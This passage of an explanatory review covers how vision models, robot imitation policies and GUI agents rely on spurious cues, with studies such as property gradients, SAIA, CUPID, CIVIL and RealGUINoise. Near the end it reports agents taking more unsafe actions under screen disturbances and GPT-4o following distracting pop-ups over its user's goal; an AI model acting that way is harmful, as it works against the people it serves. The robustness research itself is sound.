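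| Training photographs | Accuracy on all animals | Accuracy on dark cats and light dogs | Accuracy on light cats and dark dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (unbiased) | 91% | 93% | 89% |
| Dark cats and light dogs | 69% | 94% | 46% |
| Light cats and dark dogs | 71% | 48% | 93% |

When the link between colour and animal was reversed, the two biased networks did about as well as guessing. They therefore relied only partly on the cue, as did the networks trained on Waterbirds, and their accuracies don't show whether fur colour decided the classification of any particular photograph.

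### Darkening a dog in small steps

To find out, Penzel and Denzler used an image editor that follows written instructions, such as "change the fur color to black". The editor is a diffusion model, which produces a picture by removing noise in stages. At each stage it predicts the noise twice, once with the instruction and once without, and multiplies the difference by a factor *s*:

```
prediction used = without instruction + s · (with instruction − without instruction)
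```

A larger *s* makes the edit stronger. If one number in the prediction is 0.5 without the instruction and 0.4 with it, the editor uses 0.4 when *s* is 1 and 0.2 when *s* is 3. The researchers raised *s* from 1.05 to 14.7 in steps of 0.15, which gave 92 versions of the same dog with gradually darker fur. They ran every version through the networks and recorded the output for "cat".

Their score, the expected property gradient magnitude, is the average size of the change in output per step:

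```
score = average of | change in output per step |
```

A score of 0.01 means the output moves by one percentage point per step on average. Because the score ignores the direction of each change, it also captures effects that reverse. Suppose someone's hair turns from brown to grey to white over 100 steps. A network's output for "old" might rise from 20% to 80% and then fall back to 20%, because some young people dye their hair white. Comparing only the first and last pictures would show no effect, but the score is about 0.012.

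Random fluctuations can also produce a high score, so the researchers added a significance test. They shuffle the outputs 10,000 times, recalculate the score each time and check whether the original score is unusual among the shuffled ones. For example, outputs of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 change by 0.1 per step in that order, but by 0.275 on average when shuffled to 0.3, 0.1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.4. A smooth trend therefore has an unusually low score for its set of outputs, while a regular zigzag has an unusually high one. The test can detect a systematic response, but a tiny one passes as easily as a large one.

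### Responses of the three networks

The table gives the scores for one light-furred dog and the average fur score for all the dark-furred cats in the test set, whose fur the editor lightened.

| Network | Fur, one dog | Background, one dog | Fur edit changed the decision on the dog | Fur, all dark cats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 0.0099 | 0.00060 | No | 0.0015 |
| Trained on dark cats | 0.0109 | 0.00006 | Yes | 0.0047 |
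| Trained on dark dogs | 0.0110 | 0.00013 | Yes | 0.0031 |

All these responses were significant for the single dog, even the tiny ones to a darker background. Fur colour had a far larger effect than the background and reversed the decisions of both biased networks. An explanation that cites fur colour is therefore faithful but, like the one about menu style, gives no good reason for the decision.

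The networks' scores hardly differed on this dog. The unbiased network's output for "cat" also rose as the dog darkened, although it never crossed the threshold. A correlation in the training data cannot easily explain this, since dark fur was slightly more common among the dogs (47%) than among the cats (44%). Black fur may make a dog's face harder to see, or the editor may have changed something besides colour. The difference was clearer across the whole test set, where the biased networks' average scores were two to four times as high as the unbiased network's.

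Penzel and Denzler also compared their score with six heatmap methods at predicting whether an edit would change a network's decision. For the heatmaps, they measured how much the map changed after the edit. On the biased networks, their score was right in 82% to 84% of cases and the heatmaps in 57% to 68%. The comparison favours the score because they calculate it from the outputs that determine the decision, and anyone who has those outputs can check directly whether the decision changed. The result still shows that a changed heatmap is a poor sign of a changed decision.

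Penzel and Denzler also tested skin cancer networks, fading the coloured patches from the earlier studies into ten photographs of melanomas instead of using an image editor. Networks trained on data in which half of the benign lesions had patches scored between 0.002 and 0.005, while networks trained without patches scored at most 0.0006. However, the network that Nauta and colleagues retrained without patches had still missed many cancers when a patch was next to them. Penzel and Denzler used only melanomas that both kinds of network had classified correctly, so their sample may understate such failures.

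### Hair colour over the course of training

The same method can show when during training a network relies on a property. Penzel and Denzler trained eight network designs to judge from portraits whether a person is young. In the dataset, people labelled young rarely have grey hair. They trained each design once from random weights and once from weights already trained on ImageNet. Before training and after each of 100 passes through the data, they turned one young person's hair grey in steps and recorded the network's response.

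In all eight designs, the networks that started from ImageNet weights had a higher average score than those that started from random weights. For DenseNet121, grey hair changed the decision at 86 of the 101 checks with ImageNet weights and at 5 with random weights. The effect of hair colour also rose and fell sharply, even late in training, although DenseNet121 classified the original portrait correctly after every pass. So two versions of a network saved a few passes apart can give the same answer while relying on hair colour to very different degrees.

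In a second portrait, hair colour had almost no effect on any of the networks. The researchers suspect that the person's visible makeup, which is strongly correlated with the label "young", mattered more. The training curves therefore show how the networks treated one face, and they could look different for another.

### Toy animals on a turntable

For a test without edited images, Penzel and Denzler photographed a toy elephant, giraffe and stegosaurus as each made a full turn on a turntable. They used CLIP, a popular model that scores how well a picture matches a text, to compare each photograph with ten descriptions of each animal.

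CLIP's scores depended significantly on the angle. The stegosaurus matched its descriptions best from the side and worst from the front or back. The scores for the wrong animals were also near their highest from the front or back, but CLIP still chose the right animal at every angle. The object stays the same by construction in this test, which no image editor can guarantee.

### An agent that proposes the property

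In all these experiments, the researchers chose the property themselves. Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, automated this step with a system called SAIA:

1. An agent built on the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet examines pictures that score highly for a concept, such as "teddy bear", and lists attributes that the model under study may rely on.
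2. It writes and runs code that generates or edits pictures to test these attributes, then settles on a conclusion.
3. A separate language model writes ten descriptions of pictures that should score highly if the conclusion is right, and ten of pictures that should not. All of them contain a teddy bear, but only the first ten have the attribute.
4. An image generator draws the pictures, and the model under study scores them.
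5. If the average scores of the two groups are too close, the agent examines the mismatches and starts again with new hypotheses.

In one run, the agent concluded that a model gave higher scores to pictures of teddy bears in educational settings. It revised this hypothesis when the highest-scoring test pictures showed a child playing with the bear. The agent can take up to ten rounds per run, but most runs ended after two to four. Ten rounds cost about $3.

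To measure SAIA's success, Li and colleagues built 130 models, each known to rely on one of 18 types of attribute. Each model combines an object detector with an attribute detector. For instance, a "bird on a beach" model returns the bird detector's full score if the attribute detector finds a beach, and a reduced score otherwise.

The researchers compared SAIA with three alternatives: MAIA, an earlier agent that runs experiments but does not check its conclusion; the best of ten MAIA runs; and a method that described the highest-scoring pictures without any experiments. SAIA's conclusions were the best at predicting high and low scores on new generated pictures, and its predictions improved over the rounds. This measure may favour SAIA because it resembles the check that SAIA uses to revise its hypotheses. When GPT-4 judged which of two conclusions was closer to the truth, it preferred SAIA's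 in 59% to 62% of comparisons for models with a strong reliance, a modest advantage over the 50% that would mean no preference.

Ten further models relied on two attributes. SAIA found both attributes in four of the five models that required them together, but in only one of the five where either was enough. One of these five preferred benches that were wooden or on a beach, but SAIA reported a preference for traditional park benches in natural settings. MAIA never found both attributes.

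### Findings in widely used models

Li and colleagues then applied SAIA to CLIP and to YOLOv8, a detector that they tested on objects relevant to self-driving cars. They checked SAIA's conclusions on real photographs with and without the attribute. The table gives the average scores, which are on different scales for the two models.

| Model and concept | Attribute | Generated pictures, with and without | Real photographs, with and without |
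|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, teacher | Classroom | 0.22 and 0.17 | 0.25 and 0.23 |
| CLIP, scientist | Traditional laboratory | 0.22 and 0.16 | 0.21 and 0.17 |
| YOLOv8, biker | View from behind or at 45 degrees | 0.35 and 0.32 | 0.18 and 0.03 |
| YOLOv8, pedestrian | Pedestrian crossing | 0.54 and 0.33 | 0.49 and 0.07 |

All the differences are in the expected direction, but CLIP's reliance on classrooms looks weak in real photographs. For a third CLIP concept, wine glasses, the difference shrank from 0.06 to 0.01.

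Whether these attributes are spurious depends on the task. A classroom is reasonable evidence that an adult is a teacher, because their appearance alone says little about their job. But a car that detects pedestrians mainly at crossings would be dangerous, because people also walk elsewhere. Li and colleagues leave it to the user to judge whether an attribute is spurious.

The pedestrian result needs a stricter test, though, because photographs with and without a crossing may differ in other ways, such as how large or how far away the people are. Editing the crossing out of a photograph without changing the pedestrian would show how much the crossing itself contributes. SAIA has an editing tool that could attempt this.

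### When an edit changes more than one property

Such a test would still depend on the editor. The supplement to *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* shows two failed attempts to change only the background. In one, the animal changed more than the background, and in the other the editor replaced the animal. For a larger test on twenty photographs, the researchers instead used a simple formula to brighten or darken the pixels towards the edges. The unbiased network still misclassified some dogs as cats at the strongest settings, perhaps because the darkening had reached the animals.

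In *Counterfactual Image Editing*, Pan and Bareinboim (2024) proved that this problem has no general solution. Images and their labels alone almost never determine what an image would look like if one feature were different, because different causal processes can produce the same collection of images but different edited versions. Knowing which features cause which does not remove the ambiguity. In their example, older people in a collection of portraits are mostly men, so an editor that ages a woman may also turn her into a man. In their method, the user specifies which features matter, and the editor keeps those features consistent with the causal relationships.

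Penzel and Denzler rely on a similar idea. A person can look at the edited photographs and reject those in which the wrong thing has changed. This wouldn't catch faint patterns that the editor leaves in the pixels, and networks can respond strongly to such patterns. The background edit on the single dog offers some reassurance, because it came from the same editor and hardly changed the outputs.

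Another safeguard is to apply the same edits to a model that should not react to them. Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023) did this with chest X-rays in *RadEdit*. They wanted images of patients with a chest drain but no collapsed lung, a combination that appeared only 16 times in their real test set. An existing editing method tended to remove the drain along with the collapsed lung, because its diffusion model had learned to associate the two. The researchers therefore marked one area for the editor to change and another for it to keep.

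The accuracy of a standard classifier fell from 93.3% to 17.9% on the edited X-rays. The accuracy of a second classifier, which had also learned to outline collapsed lungs and drains, fell only from 93.7% to 81.7%. If faults in the edited pictures had caused most of the errors, the second classifier should have failed too. The unbiased network provides the same comparison in the experiment with cats and dogs, but someone examining a single existing model may not have one. Pérez-García and colleagues also acknowledge that they cannot completely rule out unwanted changes. Their masks work only if the two features are in different places, so they would not help separate the colour of a dog's fur from its texture.

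A control that takes less work is to make irrelevant edits. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) tests whether changing the evidence that a model cites moves its prediction in the expected direction. Edits to the cited evidence did so in 66.7% of cases, compared with 46.1% for random edits and 49.1% for irrelevant edits. The measure counts even small movements, so an aimless edit could easily score near 50% by chance. The meaningful result is therefore the margin of about 18 to 21 points over the controls.

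### Properties that nobody thinks of

Penzel and Denzler acknowledge that their method cannot discover a property by itself, and suggest combining it with methods that search for concepts. They tried two such methods on their own networks. For the network trained on dark cats, "darkness" was among the words closest to one of the concepts, but they note that a user who didn't know how they had trained the network would have found it hard to discover the bias from the example pictures.

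SAIA's search depends on what its language model treats as plausible. Li and colleagues' tests included models with unusual biases, such as a tie detector that responds more strongly when a woman wears the tie. SAIA's conclusions were less accurate for these models, though they still improved over the rounds. The image generator made the task harder because it almost always drew a man when given the prompt "a person wearing a tie". If every test picture shows a man, SAIA cannot discover that gender matters because it has no pictures of women for comparison.

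The researchers therefore deliberately interfered with the generator. When they replaced half of the agent's descriptions with blank ones, the agent noticed the problem in 80% of the affected trials. When they made the generator favour men or women to varying degrees, SAIA still found that a tie detector relied on men, but it needed more rounds when the generator also favoured men.

Every attribute in the benchmark also has a short description, because the attribute detectors need one. The benchmark therefore doesn't test whether SAIA would detect a faint tint or a pattern of scattered pixels.

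### Correlated properties

Some properties are hard to change separately even in principle. In *Analyzing the Behavior of Cauliflower Harvest-Readiness Models by Investigating Feature Relevances*, Penzel, Kierdorf and colleagues examined networks that predict from drone photographs whether a cauliflower is ready to harvest. They edited no images but tested whether the predictions varied with a property among plants with the same correct label. One network's predictions varied with both the brightness of the photograph and the date of recording. But brightness and date are linked, because some recording days were sunnier than others.

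An experimenter could test the first property by brightening a photograph. To test the date, the experimenter would have to decide which visible differences it stands for, such as the light or the size of the plants, and test those instead.

Age turns hair grey, so Pan and Bareinboim argue that editing someone's age should sometimes change their hair as well, but not their gender. Keeping the hair fixed measures the effect of the other signs of age, while letting it change measures the effect of ageing as a whole. Both tests are legitimate, but they can give different scores for the same network.

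*CASL* (2026) proposes a measure that uses a classifier for each attribute to compare an edit's intended change with its unintended changes to other attributes. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2022) point out in *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations* that many attributes in a standard collection of portraits are correlated, so the classifiers in such a measure may have learned the same correlations. A makeup detector that partly relies on signs of youth could classify someone's makeup as removed when the edit had only made them look older.

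## Background colour in robot demonstrations

In imitation learning, a person steers a robot arm through a task several dozen times. Each recording, called a demonstration, pairs each camera image with the movement the person chose at that moment. A neural network then learns to predict the movements from the images. Unlike game-playing agents that learn from rewards, a network trained only by imitation gets no information about whether its own actions work.

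### Causal confusion

Demonstrations show what the person did but not why, so a policy can connect the right movement with the wrong feature. Researchers call this causal confusion, a term from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) by De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes their best-known example. One driving model receives images of the road and the dashboard, while another receives the same images with the dashboard masked out. A dashboard light comes on as soon as the driver brakes, and the first model learns to brake only when the light is on.

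Suppose a recording of 1,000 frames contains one braking manoeuvre of 30 frames. The light lags the driver's action by one frame, so it is off in the first braking frame and on in the first frame after braking ends. A policy that copied the light would be right in 998 frames. But if it drove the car, it would never start to brake, because the light comes on only after someone brakes. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) points out that the confounder is the hazard on the road, which causes both the braking and the light.

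De Haan and colleagues found that policies with access to more information performed worse in several tasks. They also cite an earlier driving experiment in which policies given the car's past positions predicted held-out demonstrations better but drove much worse.

More demonstrations do not help if the correlation holds in all of them. In *CIVIL* (2025), Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues give the example of a cup that always stands next to a bowl. Let each row of a table *X* list the positions of the objects at one moment, and suppose that multiplying *X* by the weights *w*\* gives the person's movements. If the bowl's position always matches the cup's, there are other weights *v* for which *Xv* = 0. For example, *v* could take all the weight off the cup and put it on the bowl. Then:

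```
X(w* + v)  =  Xw* + Xv  =  Xw*
```

The weights *w*\* + *v* fit every demonstration as well as *w*\* does, because *Xv* is zero. When someone moves the bowl, *Xv* is no longer zero, and a robot using *w*\* + *v* reaches for the wrong place.

*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists further cases. A driving policy that receives the car's speed can learn that a stopped car stays stopped, and some robots associate movements with a camera viewpoint and ignore their instructions. Some researchers dispute that causal confusion is the cause and argue instead that a policy's own actions lead it into situations the demonstrations don't cover. Having an expert correct the policy while it operates can help across cases, but it is expensive. The other remedies each address one case, and nobody has shown that any of them works for another.

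### The bookshelf experiment

Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, set up a real task with a deliberate spurious correlation. A robot arm had to take a particular book off a shelf. If the book stood alone, the robot could pull it out sideways. If another book lay on top, the robot had to pull the target upwards so that the other book would not fall. The 120 demonstrations contained equal numbers of both movements, but not against each background:

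| Target book | Right movement | White background | Dark background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | Sideways | 60 | 0 |
| Under another book | Upwards | 20 | 40 |

The book on top determines the right movement in every demonstration. A policy that used only the background, pulling sideways against white and upwards against dark, would match 100 of the 120 demonstrations, or 83%.

The researchers then tested a trained policy against the white background, with slight changes in the number and position of the other books. It succeeded in 11 of 25 trials (44%). It often pulled the target sideways from under another book, which then fell. The background therefore seems to have influenced the policy even though a perfect cue was available, as in the experiments by Nagarajan and colleagues.

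CUPID identified the demonstrations that contributed most to the failures, which were mainly sideways pulls against the white background. The researchers removed half of the demonstrations on this basis and trained a new policy, which succeeded in 84% of 25 trials. With so few trials, the 95% uncertainty ranges are wide (roughly 27% to 63% before and 65% to 94% after), but they do not overlap.

The improvement is less conclusive evidence about the background's effect. Removing sideways pulls weakened their link with the white background, but it also made upward pulls more common overall. The new policy might therefore pull upwards more often against any background, which the trials cannot rule out because they all used a white one. A direct test would place the same books against both backgrounds and compare the robot's movements.

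### How CUPID scores a demonstration

Agia and colleagues take the kind of influence score that Adebayo and colleagues used on X-rays and extend it from single predictions to whole attempts at a task:

1. They train a policy on all the demonstrations.
2. They let the robot attempt the task 25 times and give each attempt a result *R* of +1 for success or −1 for failure.
3. For every action in an attempt, they estimate how much each step of a demonstration made that action more likely.
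4. They add up these influences, multiply the sum by *R* and average over the attempts.
5. They remove the demonstrations with the lowest scores and train a new policy.

If *H* is the number of steps in an attempt, the score of a demonstration is:

```
score = average over attempts of  (R / H) · Σ Σ influence(demonstration step, attempt step)
```

The score estimates how the policy's average result would change if training gave the demonstration slightly more weight. The policy's weights affect the result only through the probabilities of the actions, so the researchers can estimate the score from those probabilities and the observed results, without a model of how the gripper and the books move.

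Suppose the robot makes one failed and one successful attempt. A sideways demonstration has a total influence per step of 3 on the failed attempt and 1 on the successful one, so its score is (−3 + 1) / 2 = −1. An upward demonstration has influences of 0.5 and 2, so its score is (−0.5 + 2) / 2 = 0.75. CUPID would remove the sideways demonstration first, although the person in it did nothing wrong.

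With few attempts the scores are noisy, but CUPID uses only their order. In simulations, the order settled after 25 to 50 attempts for two tasks and after 50 to 100 for a more complex one. The method adds up the scores as if each demonstration acted independently, which becomes less accurate when many are removed or kept at once. Calculating the scores takes about as much computing as training the policy.

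Two other ways of selecting demonstrations did not solve the bookshelf problem. DemInf favours demonstrations with predictable movements, so it kept too many of the simpler sideways pulls. Demo-SCORE trains a classifier to distinguish images of successful and failed attempts, then keeps the demonstrations it classifies as successful. The robot mostly failed when another book lay on top, so the classifier appears to have used the stacked book to predict failure. Removing demonstrations with stacked books would strengthen the spurious correlation.

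### Training examples as an explanation

CUPID produces a ranked list of demonstrations, whereas a heatmap of a failed attempt would mark areas of the camera image, perhaps the wall behind the shelf. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) presents the ranking as a form of interpretability because it traces a robot's successes and failures to the data behind them.

A person still has to work out what the listed demonstrations have in common. All 60 sideways demonstrations show a white background, a book standing alone and a sideways pull, and the list doesn't show which of these the policy used. A reader could compare them with the 20 upward pulls against white, suspect the background, and then change it to test that suspicion. Agia and colleagues leave the interpretation of influential demonstrations to future work. Users may find this interpretation difficult,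 since in the trial by Adebayo and colleagues, influential training examples did not help participants tell a spurious model from a normal one.

On the other hand, an engineer can act on the list without naming the cue. This could help with a tint or faint pattern that a heatmap cannot locate, and it also helps when the relevant change is invisible. In another experiment, a robot had to move a box under a shelf, either by sliding it or by picking it up and setting it down in front of the shelf first. Two thirds of the 120 demonstrations showed sliding. The researchers then changed how the weight was distributed inside the box, which made sliding unreliable, and the policy failed every time. The box looked the same, so no heatmap could have marked the change. CUPID traced the failures to the sliding demonstrations, and policies trained on the selected data succeeded in 84% to 88% of attempts.

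CUPID needs data from failures, or at least from attempts under the new conditions. A developer who had tested the box only with its original weight distribution would have had no reason to remove the sliding demonstrations.

### Measuring reliance on irrelevant areas

Before a policy fails, a developer may want to know how much it relies on irrelevant parts of the image. *Embodied Interpretability* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure of this for vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction, such as "stack the other cups on top of the red cup", and return movements. The paper cites earlier findings that such models often attend to the background and produce similar movements even when the images are completely masked.

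Their method first makes a heatmap by intervention, much like the blurring method for Atari agents, but it blurs several random areas at once. It compares the movement *a* that the policy chooses for the original image with the movement *a_k* that it chooses for the *k*-th blurred version. The squared difference counts towards every area that was blurred in that version:

```
importance of an area  =  average of ‖a_k − a‖² over the versions in which the area is blurred
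```

The researchers use 100 blurred versions for each moment. They then divide the image into the robot, the objects and surfaces needed for the task, and everything else, such as walls, reflections and unrelated objects. The nuisance mass ratio is the share of the most important areas that belong to this last group:

```
nuisance mass ratio  =  (important areas that are irrelevant) / (all important areas)
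```

If 6 of the 20 most important areas are on the wall, the ratio is 0.3. An ideal policy would have a ratio close to 0.

Zhang and colleagues tested one model, π0.5, in a simulator. They trained it on 3,600 demonstrations of 18 tasks, then tested it on those tasks and 23 new ones, with 25 attempts per task for each of five random seeds.

| Tasks | Number | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | 18 | 59% |
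| New, with similar objects or actions | 13 | 29% |
| New, with different objects and actions | 10 | 17% |

Tasks with a higher nuisance mass ratio had lower success rates. The correlation was −0.77, so the ratio accounts for about 59% of the variation in success. This was the strongest correlation among five definitions of "most important", which ranged from the top 1% to the top 20%.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the ratio predicts how well a policy generalises, but their correlation is across tasks for a single model. Task novelty could be a confounder, because an unfamiliar scene may make a model both fail more often and react more erratically to blurring. Task difficulty also matters. The model never managed to put a shape into a shape sorter, probably because this requires precision, even though the task was in its training data. Comparing several policies on the same tasks would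 better show whether the ratio can identify which policy will fail under new conditions.

The heatmaps tracked changes in movement better than two alternatives, one based on the model's attention and one on the size of its internal signals. The researchers altered the irrelevant areas in 1,000 recordings and checked whether larger changes in the heatmap accompanied larger changes in the movement. The correlations were 0.64 to 0.78 for their method, 0.49 to 0.64 for attention and 0.33 to 0.47 for signal size. The test favours their method, which calculates the heatmap from changes in movement. Even so, the result is a further reason not to treat attention as a record of what influenced a decision.

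The method takes about 5 seconds per decision, compared with 0.08 seconds for the decision itself, so it is suitable for checking a policy but too slow to monitor a moving robot. It also requires someone to define the irrelevant areas. The simulator outlines every object exactly, but on a real robot another model would have to do this, and its errors would distort the ratio.

### Teachers who mark what matters

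The person giving the demonstrations already knows which objects matter. Dai and colleagues use this knowledge in CIVIL, which works as follows:

1. The teacher sticks small printed cubes onto the important objects, so that the camera can track their positions, and names objects aloud during the demonstration ("pick up the cup").
2. Software finds these objects in the recorded images, blanks out everything else and paints over the markers.
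3. A network learns to summarise each masked image as a short list of numbers, from which the policy predicts the teacher's movements. Some of these numbers must match the positions of the markers.
4. A second network learns to produce the same numbers from the complete image. The robot can then work without markers or spoken instructions.

The second network could reintroduce the problem. If the cup always stands next to the bowl, the network can predict the cup's position from the bowl's. CIVIL can reduce this risk with extra images that show the objects in new positions. These images need markers and object names but no demonstrated movements.

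The table compares CIVIL with plain imitation. In the simulated task, the robot had to pick up a red block after 120 demonstrations in which the block was on the left or right side of the table, never in the middle. In the user study, ten people taught a real robot to place a cup under a coffee machine.

| Test | Plain imitation | CIVIL |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated block, left or right | over 50% | over 80% |
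| Simulated block, middle | under 20% | almost 100% |
| Cup and coffee machine | about 40% | over 77% |

The participants had five minutes for each method, enough for about 11 plain demonstrations or 9 with markers and speech, so the extra information helped more than the demonstrations it replaced. Eight of the ten had interacted with robots before, and people without that experience might find the markers harder to use.

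Neither test isolates causal confusion. In the simulation, CIVIL was also trained on extra images with the block in random positions, while plain imitation was not. In the user study, the cup always started in the same place, yet the robot failed to pick it up in 48% of trials with plain imitation and 15% with CIVIL. Much of the gain may therefore have come from more precise information about positions.

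Four other tasks on a real table did include planted correlations. In one, the robot had to stir vegetables or scoop meat, and during training a tomato can always appeared with the vegetables and a sauce bottle with the meat. When the researchers broke these correlations, CIVIL succeeded significantly more often than two methods that also receive information about the relevant objects. The researchers did not test plain imitation on these tasks.

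Dai and colleagues acknowledge that a teacher may forget an important object or name an irrelevant one. In the bookshelf example, masking would remove the coloured background from the training images. But if the teacher mentioned only the target book, masking could also remove the book on top, the only thing that determines the right movement.

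## Changed interfaces and misleading context in vision-language models

The robots in the demonstration experiments learned from datasets small enough for a researcher to search for misleading patterns. Nobody can do this for a general vision-language model, which takes pictures and text as input, answers in text, and has learned from trillions of fragments of both. (The vision-language-action models that steer robots are closely related.) Such varied training might break most spurious correlations, since almost every object appears somewhere in an unusual setting. These models can also state reasons for their answers, which could make any remaining spurious cue easy to find.

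### Restyled and zoomed web pages

An agent that operates software from screenshots has to find the right element before it can click on it. Wang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-Perturbed*, tested this step with 390 clicks from recorded web tasks. They reloaded each saved page in four versions:

- the original page
- a restyled page, with a new visual theme and the buttons in a different order
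- the page at 70% zoom
- the page with text up to 20% smaller

They checked by hand that the instruction still identified exactly one element in every version. A direct instruction named the element, as in "Click on 'Submit' button". A relational instruction gave its position, as in "Click on the button above 'Email'". The three models all had seven billion parameters and were derived from Qwen2.5-VL, but their further training differed. The table gives the share of clicks that landed on the right element.

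| Model | Direct, original page | Direct, 70% zoom | Relational, original page | Relational, 70% zoom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTA1 | 92.8% | 89.2% | 65.8% | 57.8% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 91.0% | 84.9% | 35.0% | 29.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 86.9% | 83.6% | 45.0% | 40.1% |

Zooming out lowered accuracy by 3 to 8 points, a statistically significant drop in 9 of 12 comparisons. Restyling and smaller text lowered it by at most 2.8 points, and only one of those 24 comparisons was significant. Restyling still changed the outcome of 14.9% of clicks, almost as many as zooming (15.5%), but it turned misses into hits nearly as often as hits into misses, so average accuracy changed less.

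This result is somewhat reassuring for a company that updates its software, but the test differs from the two-office example, where menu style was correlated with the right decision in training. A model that can find a "Submit" button in any theme might still let the theme influence whether it approves an application.

Wang and colleagues conclude from the zoom results that the models had learned where elements usually are. At 70% zoom, an element that was 1,000 pixels from the left edge and 500 from the top moves to about 700 and 350. They saw models click on whatever now occupied the target's old position, but they give only examples and no count, so it isn't clear how many of the errors this explains. Zooming out also roughly halves a target's area (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49), which makes it easier to miss even for a model that is looking in the right place. Adding a banner at the top of the page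 would separate the two explanations, because it would move the target without shrinking it. The models still hit more than 80% of directly named targets after the zoom, so they cannot have relied on fixed positions alone.

The much larger drop of 27 to 56 points comes from switching from direct to relational instructions, not from changing the picture. It suggests that the models often match words instead of working out the layout. For example, one model that had to click on the "First Name" text box clicked on the label next to it.

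### Further training on altered pages

In the video game experiments, variety in training made it harder for an agent to rely on irrelevant details. Wang and colleagues tried the same approach, training UI-TARS-1.5 on altered pages. They used LoRA, a common method that takes little compute. It leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small add-on, here equal to 0.042% of the model's parameters.

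None of the mixtures of altered pages improved average accuracy. After training, zooming out still lowered accuracy by 5.4 to 6.0 points, about as much as before. When the training set was increased from 6,500 to about 25,000 examples, accuracy fell from 85.3% to 77.2% on zoomed pages with direct instructions, and by about 6 points on the desktop part of a standard test.

Training on 25,000 ordinary screenshots from other collections did not help either, so the researchers suspect the training method more than the data. They believe the small add-on memorised peculiarities of the altered pages. The method also rewards the model for reproducing the right coordinates, whether or not it used the layout to find them. GTA1 fits this suspicion. Its developers started from UI-TARS-1.5 and used reinforcement learning with a reward for successful clicks, and GTA1 is 31 points more accurate than UI-TARS-1.5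 on relational instructions. But GTA1 also learned from different data, and it lost the most accuracy on relational instructions when the page was zoomed out. Full retraining on altered pages might still work, since Wang and colleagues tested only the add-on.

### Pop-ups, delays and lists of elements

An agent that misses a click can still complete its task, because it can notice the mistake and try again. To measure performance on complete tasks, Wu, Zhang and colleagues added 42 kinds of everyday disturbance to 172 web tasks and 35 phone tasks in *RealGUINoise* (September 2026). They tested seven agents, most of them running on GPT-5.5. Each agent had three attempts of up to ten steps, and a task counted as completed if one attempt succeeded.

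Disturbances lowered every agent's task completion score, by between 13.8% and 78.6% of its original value. The best web agent fell from 85.6% to 71.4%. Two phone agents each completed 14 of the 35 tasks on undisturbed screens, but with disturbances one completed 9 and the other 3. People who tried a sample of the disturbed tasks completed all of them.

| What the disturbance changes | Relative drop in completed tasks |
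|---|---|
| How the screen looks | 16.0% |
| How the interface responds to actions | 23.1% |
| What the content seems to mean | 26.7% |
| When information appears | 35.3% |

Changes in appearance did the least harm, and some, such as a blurred grey screen, made almost no difference. Restyling also had a small effect in the click test. Not all the drops indicate spurious correlations, because an incoming call that interrupts a task would be a problem even for an agent that had learned to use only relevant features.

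Even when an agent succeeded both with and without a disturbance, it took different steps in the two runs. Wu and colleagues counted the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one run into the other, and divided by the length of the undisturbed run. The average was 0.81, or about eight edits for a ten-step run. Two undisturbed runs of the same agent would also differ somewhat, so the disturbances may not account for the whole figure. Unsafe actions also became more common with disturbances. For Anthropic's computer-use agent, the share of runs without an unsafe action fell from 98.6% to 78.6%.

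Some of the agents work from the page's code or from extracted text, which resembles turning a screenshot into named features before fitting a decision tree. These agents were not consistently more robust. When the screen's appearance changed, performance fell more for several agents that choose from a list of elements than for agents that click on coordinates in the screenshot. Wu and colleagues call this finding exploratory because the agents also differ in many other ways.

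An earlier experiment avoids that difficulty by giving the same model different inputs. In *Caution for the Environment*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) inserted harmless distractions, such as advertising pop-ups and invented search results, into 1,198 screen situations. With only a screenshot, GPT-4o followed the pop-up instead of its user's goal in 6.5% of cases. When the researchers added a written list of the available actions, this rose to 26.0%, and the share of correct actions fell from 86.6% to 73.0%. The list included the pop-up's buttons alongside the useful ones, without indicating which served the user's goal. However, a related model, GPT-4V, followed invented search results less often with the list (2.4%) than without it (4.8%). Both models are old, but a list could fail to help newer models for the same reason.

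### The same app for different users

Personal content also changes what a screen shows. Two people who open the same shopping app see different products, and an agent has to find the right one among them. In *Can Agents Work for Everyone?* (October 2026), Park, Shim and Gong filled ten phone apps with content for ten invented users. The apps worked the same way for everyone, so the researchers could give an agent the same task on each user's phone.

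The six agents completed about half of the 1,200 tasks. Their average success rate ranged from 43.8% to 53.1% depending on the user. The best agent succeeded for all ten users on only 25.8% of the tasks. The researchers also divided each task into intermediate goals. The share of these goals that agents reached was 12 percentage points lower on screens with personal content than on screens that look the same for everyone.

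Part of this gap comes from the difficulty of the tasks rather than from personalisation. Picking one video from a list of twenty is harder than pressing a standard navigation button, even if every user has the same twenty videos. The differences between users are better evidence of an effect of personalisation, because some tasks had identical instructions and targets for everyone. On those tasks, success still varied by 6.9 points between the best and worst user.

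When the agent erred, it often chose an item similar to the requested one. In one example, it opened a post with a similar title instead of scrolling to find the correct one, even though the instruction gave the exact title. An agent that has mostly seen the requested item near the top of a list could learn to take the closest match on the screen. Park and colleagues did not test whether this explains the errors.

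Training across users helped, unlike the training on altered web pages. Park and colleagues first trained a model on demonstrations, then let it attempt the same task twice on each of two users' phones. They compared the four attempts on each intermediate goal that depended on personal content. If both attempts for one user succeeded and both for the other failed, the successful attempts scored +1 and the failed ones −1. If all four succeeded, each scored 0, because the differences between the users had not affected the result.

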